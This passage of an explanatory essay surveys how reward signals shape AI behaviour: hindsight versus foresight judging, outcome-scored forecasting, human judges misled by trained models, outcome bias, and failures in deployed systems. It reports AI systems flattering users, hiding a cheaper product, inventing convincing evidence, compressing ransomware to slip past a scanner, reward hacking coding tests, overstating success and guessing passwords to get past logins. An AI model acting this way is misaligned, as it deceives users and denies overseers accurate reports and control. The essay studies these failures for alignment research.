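of the full difference, where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the best and worst reward possible in one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this margin shrinks from 9 with no hindsight to about 0.05 with 50 steps. The proof assumes that the judge sees those steps correctly, so it doesn't cover an AI that can falsify the record.

### Shops, restaurants and courses

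Liang and colleagues tested the method on online shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each conversation concerned three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see which features each option had, which it lacked and which the description left out, but the customer had to ask. Two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as the chatbots, and a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the results and gave the feedback. For each setting, the larger model picked the more satisfying conversation in each of 10,000 training pairs.

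The researchers computed the customer's true utility by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In the television example, C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

The table shows results for shopping with Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1. DPO trains the chatbot on a fixed set of comparisons. With PPO, the chatbot keeps writing new answers, and a reward model trained on the comparisons scores them.

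| Training method | What the judge saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | The conversation and a simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | The conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | The conversation and a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | The same, simulated by the chatbot's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbots trained on immediate ratings were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. PPO, which can search for new ways to please the judge, harmed customers more than DPO did. Training on hindsight ratings made average utility positive, even when the weak model simulated the results. It also more than halved the satisfaction ratings in the DPO and PPO runs that used the large world model. Some drop is expected, because an honest chatbot sometimes has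 to tell the customer that the shop has nothing suitable.

In these runs, the customer had *partial hindsight* and learned only about the product bought. With *oracle hindsight*, the customer had full information, and satisfaction and utility moved closer together. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight named only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so a customer with partial hindsight would have found nothing wrong. By the study's rule, the purchase scores 0.81. Someone who sees only the result of their own choice cannot tell what the alternatives would have given them, which also makes it hard to pay experts for advice.

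In the restaurant and course settings, immediate ratings again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

The effects also spread beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues took a Llama-3-8B model trained only on shop conversations and gave it general tests of honesty and privacy:

| Test | Before training | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
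| Spotting made-up answers to questions | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Spotting made-up statements in summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| Average on a second set of hallucination tests | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| Refusing to reveal people's email addresses | 62% | 58% | 71% |

Some of the gains from hindsight are small. The first two tests show more clearly that immediate ratings did harm that hindsight avoided.

### Two hundred shoppers

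After experimenting with simulated customers, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave each one shopping task, such as buying a television with 8K. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

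| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how well the customer did.

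The participants received a fixed fee, spent no money of their own, and chose from prewritten questions and answers, so real shoppers might be more careful. The researchers also checked whether the simulated customer's preferences matched people's. In each of ten scenarios with 30 participants, the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer.

The world model's task in these experiments was easy. It had to predict whether a product had a certain feature, and the chatbot's notes already contained the answer wherever there was one. But most advice depends on events that nobody has written down yet.

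### Rewarding forecasts

A developer who wants a better world model can train it by outcome scoring. The model forecasts the probability p that an event will happen. Later, y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and the reward is

−(p − y)².

This is the Brier rule in another form. If the real chance of the event is c, the average reward is −(p − c)² − c(1 − c). The first term is highest when p equals c, so a forecaster does best by reporting its honest estimate of c. The second term comes from the randomness of the event, which no forecaster can remove.

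Training can easily reward a forecast for being lucky. Suppose one forecast gives the bridge from earlier a 1% chance of collapse and another gives the correct chance, 30%. The 1% forecast scores better whenever the bridge holds, which happens 70% of the time. It scores worse on average only because it scores so much worse when the bridge collapses, so a training method has to preserve the size of that difference.

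The method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero does not preserve them, because it divides each answer's lead over the average by the standard deviation. With only two answers, the better one always gets a training signal of +1 and the worse one −1:

| | Bridge holds (70%) | Bridge collapses (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 1% | −0.0001 | −0.98 | −0.29 |
| Reward for forecasting 30% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
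| Signal for the 1% forecast without dividing | +0.045 | −0.245 | −0.042 |
| Signal for the 1% forecast after dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The division makes training favour the wrong forecast. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, had this problem when they trained a small reasoning model on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. With the standard method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When they stopped dividing, the share fell to 7.9%. But the model then sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so they added penalties for that.

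An earlier method from the same group seems to have the same bias. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had a model make two forecasts for each question and trained it to prefer whichever was closer to the outcome, regardless of how much closer. For any event with more than a 50% chance, the higher forecast is closer more often, so this rule favours certainty. One model's average Brier score still improved from 0.212 to 0.197 (lower is better), while a control model trained on random rankings stayed at 0.212. The share of very accurate forecasts rose from 23% to 33%, and the share of very bad ones from 7.5% to 8.5%, as one would expect if forecasts became more extreme.

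Luck may also distort the reasoning behind a forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise what happened. People similarly tend to judge a sensible decision more harshly once they know it ended badly.

### How well trained forecasters do

Later work used larger models and questions generated automatically from the news. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions, replacing the Brier rule with a logarithmic rule that gives a reward of log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between forecast probabilities and how often the events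 happened. The rows use different questions, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

| Model and test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.192 | 0.089 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus (a forecasting site) | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B, news | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |
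| GPT-OSS-120B with the Brier rule, news | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.110 | 0.057 |

Training on outcomes improved both measures every time. The trained Qwen3-32B also beat an untrained model seven times its size, but on the Polymarket questions the betting prices scored 0.151, much better than the trained model. Part of the gain for GPT-OSS-120B may come from learning to give more low forecasts, since only 28.5% of its test questions ended in "yes". Its forecasts were still much more informative than answering 28.5% every time, which would score 0.204.

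Turtel and colleagues compared five reward rules, all of which give an AI its highest expected reward for reporting its true beliefs. The choice of rule still affected calibration. The logarithmic rule gave the lowest calibration error, 0.043, while a rule that puts most weight on errors near 50% gave 0.095, barely better than no training. Such a rule gives an AI little reason to distinguish a 1% chance of collapse from a 5% one, although the decision about the truck depends on a threshold of about 2%. Each rule had only one training run in this comparison, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

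The other difficulty is the delay before outcomes are known. So far, researchers have mainly dealt with this by training on events that have already happened and showing the model only news from before a cutoff date. The events must also be more recent than the model's original training data, or the model may remember the answers. For the same reason, Turtel and colleagues let their Polymarket model see each question only once, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcome. These restrictions limit the supply of questions and favour those that resolve soon. The forecasts in the GPT-OSS-120B study were for events 7 to 90 days ahead.

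*FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains a model on live questions and gives the reward when each question resolves. Accuracy generally improved over eight days of training. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes a system that also learns from evidence that appears while a question is still open. Neither approach supplies rewards for predictions about events decades away.

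Outcome scoring is unusually safe when a model forecasts past events, because the model can't change what happened or influence the record of it. In *Future-as-Label*, a separate model determines what happened from later news, without seeing the forecasts. Its mistakes add noise, but the forecaster has no way to manipulate its judgments. The world model in RLHS is meant to have the same property. This protection weakens once people act on a model's forecasts, because the forecasts can then affect the events.

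### Should the judge see the outcome?

Farquhar and colleagues reply to RLHS in their paper on MONA. They are concerned with multi-step hacks, while RLHS targets sycophancy, which is a single-step hack. They cite the version of their loan experiment in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task as an example of hindsight failing. For future superhuman systems, they think it is safer to have judges use only foresight and to reduce single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving judges better help. Liang and colleagues do not discuss MONA.

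MONA's rule against using outcomes has an exception. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post about the method, one of MONA's developers recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the screen that appears right after each action. If the agent is booking a table and clicks on the menu by mistake, the overseer can see the error. The developer thought this was safe because the screen shows only the action's immediate effect.

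Perhaps, then, both groups are right about different cases. Hindsight might be safe if the AI is rewarded for one step at a time, or if the judge sees a simulated outcome that the AI cannot tamper with. The existing experiments allow a rough test of this idea:

| Experiment | What earns each score | Outcome used | What the outcome left out | What the AI learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping with partial hindsight | One conversation | Simulated | Products the customer didn't buy | Fewer false claims, but in one case it hid a cheaper product |
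| Forecasts of past events | One forecast | Real, and already settled | Nothing relevant | More accurate forecasts |
| Loan summaries finished by a frozen copy | One summary | Simulated | Whether nationality affected the decision | To hint at nationality |
| Camera game with ordinary training | Many moves | Real | That a box blocked the camera | To block the camera |

The loan experiment doesn't fit, because nationality affected the decisions again even though each summary was judged only on its own score and training could not change the copy. The copy read the summary, so the summary could still influence it. The customer in RLHS is also open to influence, since advice is meant to affect what the customer buys.

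The more important difference is what the outcome measured. The shopping outcome showed whether the product had the feature the customer wanted. The loan outcome showed only whether the decision matched how the loan would perform. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted this perfectly, so even a flawless simulation would have rewarded the bias. In the dishwasher case, the chatbot also did well by hiding something that the simulated result left out. Hindsight corrects a judge's false expectations about the result, but it cannot make up for a result that omits part of what the judge cares about.

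In the truck example, the result depends on what the judge looks at. Suppose the AI turns the inspection camera away, and a simulator then plays out the crossing for the judge. Crossing still averages −143 points if the judge looks at the simulated bridge, so the trick fails, but it earns 9 points, as it would in reality, if the judge looks at the simulated inspection record. A developer can easily think of showing the judge the bridge, but may not know where to look after an AI has run a company for a year.

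Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an AI is tasked with making money on a computer and discovers ransomware. A basic scanner catches the malicious code, and if training penalises the AI for being caught, the AI may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A judge who sees the resulting profits would reward the compression, but one who relies on foresight would see no reason to prefer compressed code, even without suspecting a crime.

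So hindsight looks better for short tasks whose results people can check completely, such as buying a television, and foresight for long tasks where the AI can affect the evidence or nobody can take in the whole result. Many uses of AI fall between these. For example, a shopping assistant that can also place orders, write reviews and handle complaints has many more ways to affect what its customers later see.

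No experiment seems to have compared RLHS and MONA directly. Heath comes closest, testing several ways to construct approval in the camera game, including exact, noisy, deliberately wrong and learned versions. The judge never saw a simulated result in any of them, so the study doesn't settle whether it should see one before scoring, which is where the two groups disagree.

A direct test would need a task that allows both exaggeration and tampering. For example, a shopping assistant might be able to alter the form on which customers report problems and, a few steps later, exaggerate a product's features. Researchers could train separate copies of it on immediate ratings, on simulated outcomes and on the approval used in MONA. If the argument here is right, simulated outcomes would stop the exaggeration, but they would stop the tampering only if the judge saw the product itself and not just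 the form.

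## Studies of people as judges

People's ratings can train an AI well only if the people can tell good work from bad, and training may make that harder. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after it was trained for human approval. The study used Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, which are far weaker than current models, and later work has cast doubt on its training method.

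### More approval for the same work

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could write their own tests and run the code. Judges earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

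An automatic reward replaced human judges during training. For the passages, the reward came from a model trained either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed two simple tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

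| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct only slightly more often after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. The judges did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

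After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed every test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

### A reward model that never saw the passage

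Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two serious problems in the code for the passage task. The training program cut each passage so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what was left. The reward model was not given the passage and scored each argument from only the question and the two possible answers, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

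The researchers repeated the training with general preferences, but gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full passage explains most of the gain in accuracy, but some other change stopped the decline.

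In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that training software commonly cuts long inputs. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real judges don't have time to check long documents. Many judges do lack the time, but Wen and colleagues' paper had presented its training as standard practice, and a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the text from both models.

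Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, for which the cuts affected about a third of the problems. They also accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment still shows that people given the passage accept more wrong answers from a model trained to satisfy a judge who cannot check the facts. But it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

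### More time and AI help

The judges in that study had little time and no assistance. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people more of both in *Confirmation bias*. In their first experiment, 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. They could question a model they knew was usually, but not always, right. They got 55% right without the model and 71% after about seven minutes per question with it. They would have got 75% by accepting the model's answer every time.

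In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each researched a model's answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes online per question. Half also received the model's own list of things to check. When the model was wrong, experts thought at least one item on the list was likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. Yet people with the list got 73% right, people without it got 74%, and the model again got 75%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

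An earlier experiment was more encouraging. People who chatted with a model did better than the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were right less often. They suspect that much of the benefit came from people answering when they already knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy can beat the model alone only while people know things the model doesn't.

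Accuracy also depends on which cases the overseer is shown. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

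The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences. Search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right but fell below the unaided level where it was wrong. With quotations as the only help and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

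This fits the theory of informed oversight. Quotations give the overseer some of the information the AI has, but a verdict can lead the overseer to trust the AI they are supposed to be checking. If people copy the verdict, their ratings contain the AI's errors, and training on those ratings cannot correct the errors.

As the same pool of people gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the whole set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

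Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar approach with a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 people. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, and a majority of people were right on 49.9%. The best way of combining them reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. There was little room for improvement because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

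Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the AI was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.

Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and send people the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages, but did not improve it on questions about whether an AI was behaving deceptively. If the conversation was about gardening, the AI wrote smaller questions about gardening and did not ask anyone whether the other AI was acting suspiciously. This is a problem for Ought's plan to supervise long tasks in small steps, at least if an AI chooses the steps, because the steps may leave out what matters even if people judge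 each one correctly.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more hopeful results from legal review. People checked cases against a list of requirements, with recommendations from an AI. On their own, they did worse than the AI on every requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes and did at least as well as the AI on most requirements. They sometimes followed bad advice, but they gained more from good advice than they lost from bad. Mistakes may be easier to spot with a list of specific requirements than with a general question about whether an answer is right.

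Most of the judges in these experiments were laypeople or contractors, so the results are little evidence about specialists with days to spend on a decision. Judges in Jain and colleagues' study improved with practice, which suggests that training judges could matter as much as giving them better tools. Jain, Recchia, Xu and their respective colleagues did not train an AI on the assisted ratings, so the AI's mistakes were ordinary ones. An AI that had learned from these judges would be more likely to make the mistakes the judges miss.

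### The same operation, rated twice

People who judge a decision after seeing its result make a different kind of error. One case in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man who has stopped work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

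The operation is a good bet in both versions. It gives the man an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it, as well as relief from pain. Twenty students were told to judge the quality of the thinking, and rated this decision and others like it from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating of the physician's decision was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed.

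Across all the matched cases in the experiment, success raised the rating by 0.70 points, an effect called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

The design matters because an outcome can be good evidence about a decision. If a bridge collapses under a truck, an overseer who doesn't know what the AI knew can reasonably suspect that it ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey gave the judges all the relevant information that the physician had, so the judges didn't have this reason to consider the outcome. They accept that judging by results is most useful when the decision maker knows much more than the judge, or has a reason to hide what they know. An overseer supervises a more capable AI under those conditions, so telling overseers to ignore outcomes would remove useful evidence as well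 as bias.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it.

| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

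These effects are large, but they come from a single story. Unlike the students in 1988, most participants said that outcomes *should* count. Their ratings may therefore reflect that view as well as a failure to follow their own standard. But the 44 people who said outcomes should not count still rated decisions higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96).

Experience may reduce the bias without removing it. Aiyer and colleagues cite work suggesting that it is weaker in more senior medical staff. They also cite a study in which professional basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the margin was too narrow to be informative.

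### Hindsight bias

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found a related error, hindsight bias. He gave people a description of a situation and asked how likely various outcomes were. Some of them already knew what had happened, and he asked them to answer as if they didn't. They still gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the others did.

Hindsight bias changes how likely the outcome seems to have been, whereas outcome bias changes how people rate the decision even if their estimate of that likelihood stays the same. Suppose a truck crosses a bridge that had a 1% chance of collapsing, and the bridge collapses. An overseer who now remembers the risk as 5% has hindsight bias. An overseer who still puts the risk at 1%, but rates the decision to cross as worse than they would have if the bridge had held, has outcome bias.

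Hindsight bias makes it harder to follow Christiano's suggestion of rating actions by what was best given what the AI knew. An overseer who rates the crossing by its expected value should give it 4.9 points, even after a collapse. If the overseer misremembers the danger as 5%, the same calculation gives −15.5. Collecting the rating before anyone knows the outcome is the safest way to keep the outcome from affecting it.

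### When bad luck costs too much

Outcome bias can change what an AI learns. Suppose the bridge has a 1% chance of collapse, and both the AI and the overseer know it. As before, a safe crossing is worth +10, a collapse −500 and a detour 0. Now suppose the overseer is so upset by collapses that each one gets a score of −1,500.

| How the overseer scores a crossing | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Average | What the AI learns |
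|---|---|---|---|---|
| By its expected value beforehand | +4.9 | +4.9 | +4.9 | Cross |
| By the true value of the outcome | +10 | −500 | +4.9 | Cross |
| By the outcome, with collapses over-punished | +10 | −1,500 | −5.1 | Detour |

With the inflated penalty, the AI will cross only if the risk is no higher than 10/1,510, or about 0.7%, instead of about 2%. It therefore makes a needless detour at every bridge where the risk is between those two figures.

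Scoring by the true outcome also punishes bad luck, but the luck averages out over many trials. In 100 crossings, there is about a one in four chance of two or more collapses, which is enough to make crossing look worse than the detour. In 10,000 crossings, the expected number of collapses is 100, and it would take almost 200 to make crossing look worse, which almost never happens. The inflated penalty doesn't average out, so more crossings only make the AI surer that it should take the detour.

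The bias could also make an AI too bold. An overseer who is overly impressed by success adds a little to the score of every gamble that succeeds, and if most gambles succeed, these bonuses can outweigh the rare large penalties for failure. Researchers need to know how real judges rate both the gamble and the alternative to tell whether their scores would make an AI bolder or more cautious.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30.

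| Choice | Rating if the gamble wins (80%) | Rating if the gamble loses (20%) | Average rating | Average money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | 7.5 | −6.5 | 4.7 | $240 |
| Takes the $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 10.5 | $200 |

An AI rewarded with these ratings would learn to take the $200, whereas one rewarded with the money would learn to gamble. People showed outcome bias even about the safe choice, rating it higher when the rejected gamble would have lost. But they rated even a winning gamble below the safe choice, so outcome bias isn't the main reason their ratings favor caution. They seem to have disliked the risk itself, and if avoiding risk is what they value, the AI would be right to respect that.

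Ratings of the same choices by people who aren't told the outcome would separate dislike of risk from outcome bias. Neither the 1988 experiments nor the replication collected such ratings. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues added them to a study of parents to measure separately how far good and bad outcomes shift a judgment. A developer could do the same with a sample of an AI's decisions, and correct the later ratings if bad luck shifted them more than it should.

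## What deployed systems show

Commercial AI systems learn from several kinds of judge at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. A model first imitates good responses from people or other models. It then writes its own responses, and OpenAI scores them with a weighted mix of reward signals. These cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, follows the company's written rules, and is liked by users.

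Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses a mix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Mythos 5.1, mentions language models that grade work, fixed rules that do the same, and contract workers who choose between responses. These rewards correspond roughly to the standards as follows:

| Source of the reward | Standard | How a model can score well without doing well |
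|---|---|---|
| A program that checks answers or runs tests | Outcome scoring | Find the answer elsewhere or interfere with the check |
| A model that grades the work, often against written criteria | Overseer-belief scoring, unless the grader also sees results | Do whatever the grader overrates |
| People who rate or compare responses | Overseer-belief scoring, if they rate before acting on the response | Please the person |

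AI-belief scoring comes in only indirectly, where a check is so accurate that a model does best by using everything it knows.

### OpenAI rewards thumbs-up ratings

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update's effects. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

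The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users give these ratings before they experience the results of an answer, a weakness that RLHS demonstrated with simulated shoppers. In its first statement, which a user copied into the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Besides adding the new reward, OpenAI had changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

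Suppose an honest answer scores 0.2 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 0.4 points lower on each of two new signals. If one new signal gets 20% of the weight and the main signal gets the rest, the honest answer still scores higher overall, by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A developer who tested the new signals one at a time would therefore approve both. But if both get 20%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.04.

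OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its automatic tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But the trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences between responses, and usage, so it applied much the same standard as the new reward and missed much the same things. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could settle the matter, and it gave the user trial more weight than the testers' judgement.

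OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It added sycophancy tests, gave expert testers more say, and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even if user trials look good. It did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings, which it described as often useful. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, as calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

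OpenAI's account is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer at a very large scale. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because much else changed in the same update.

In a later experiment that isolated the incentive, Biddulph and Carroll (2026, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*) trained a small model to answer simulated users who asked whether a delusional idea was true. The model earned reward for agreeing with users whose history showed uncritical trust in AI, and for giving sceptical users a reasonable answer. It learned to treat the two groups differently, and it rarely explained why in its written reasoning. A company that looked only at average quality, or relied on reading the model's reasoning, could miss harm to the most trusting users.

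### A reward that liked goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in late 2025. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this reward scored responses that mentioned either creature above other responses to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's responses as training data helped spread the habit. GPT-5.5 developed it too, because its training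 had started before anyone found the cause.

This small but steady preference is the kind of error Lindner worried about in MONA's overseers. Mentions of goblins were harmless and easy to count, but a grader with an equally slight preference for confident claims could do more damage, and nobody could find the problem by searching for a word.

### Coding agents that pass the tests

Programming seems well suited to outcome scoring because a computer can run a program and test the results. But these tests are an imperfect measure of success, since an agent that can edit files or search the web may pass them without solving the problem.

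In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that leading models were doing this. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces METR's results for different wordings of the instructions:

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
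| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All these figures are multiples of 5, which suggests 20 runs per wording, few enough that the differences between the figures may be chance. But asking for honest work clearly did not produce it, and the model can hardly have misunderstood what people wanted.

Instructions worked better on a later model. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card from April 2026, gives the rates of hacking on tasks with no honest solution:

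| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to hack | Computer use | Computer use, told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Impossible tasks are more likely to elicit such behaviour than ordinary work is, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Rogero also cites a study by the research organisation Transluce of coding sessions with real users. In nearly 2% of sessions, agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, flagrantly or with serious consequences.

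It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. According to a survey by Rogero, two comparisons found that they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third found the opposite. Models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder ones. Rogero wrote the survey for MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, and it collects failures, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

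### Rewarded cheating during training

An agent's attempt to cheat affects its later behaviour mainly if the attempt earns a reward. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports attempts and rewarded cheating separately. On coding tasks shared by Mythos 5.1 and other recent Claude models, each model tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. But on a large family of such tasks, cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

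Most attempts to cheat in coding went unrewarded. However, the figures come from another Claude model that read the episodes and judged whether the agent had cheated, so they leave out any cheating that model did not recognise.

Anthropic had more trouble with tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. A few of these tasks opened with a login page but gave the agent no valid credentials. An agent that followed the rules could not get past the page, so training favoured runs in which the agent guessed a password or found a way around the login.

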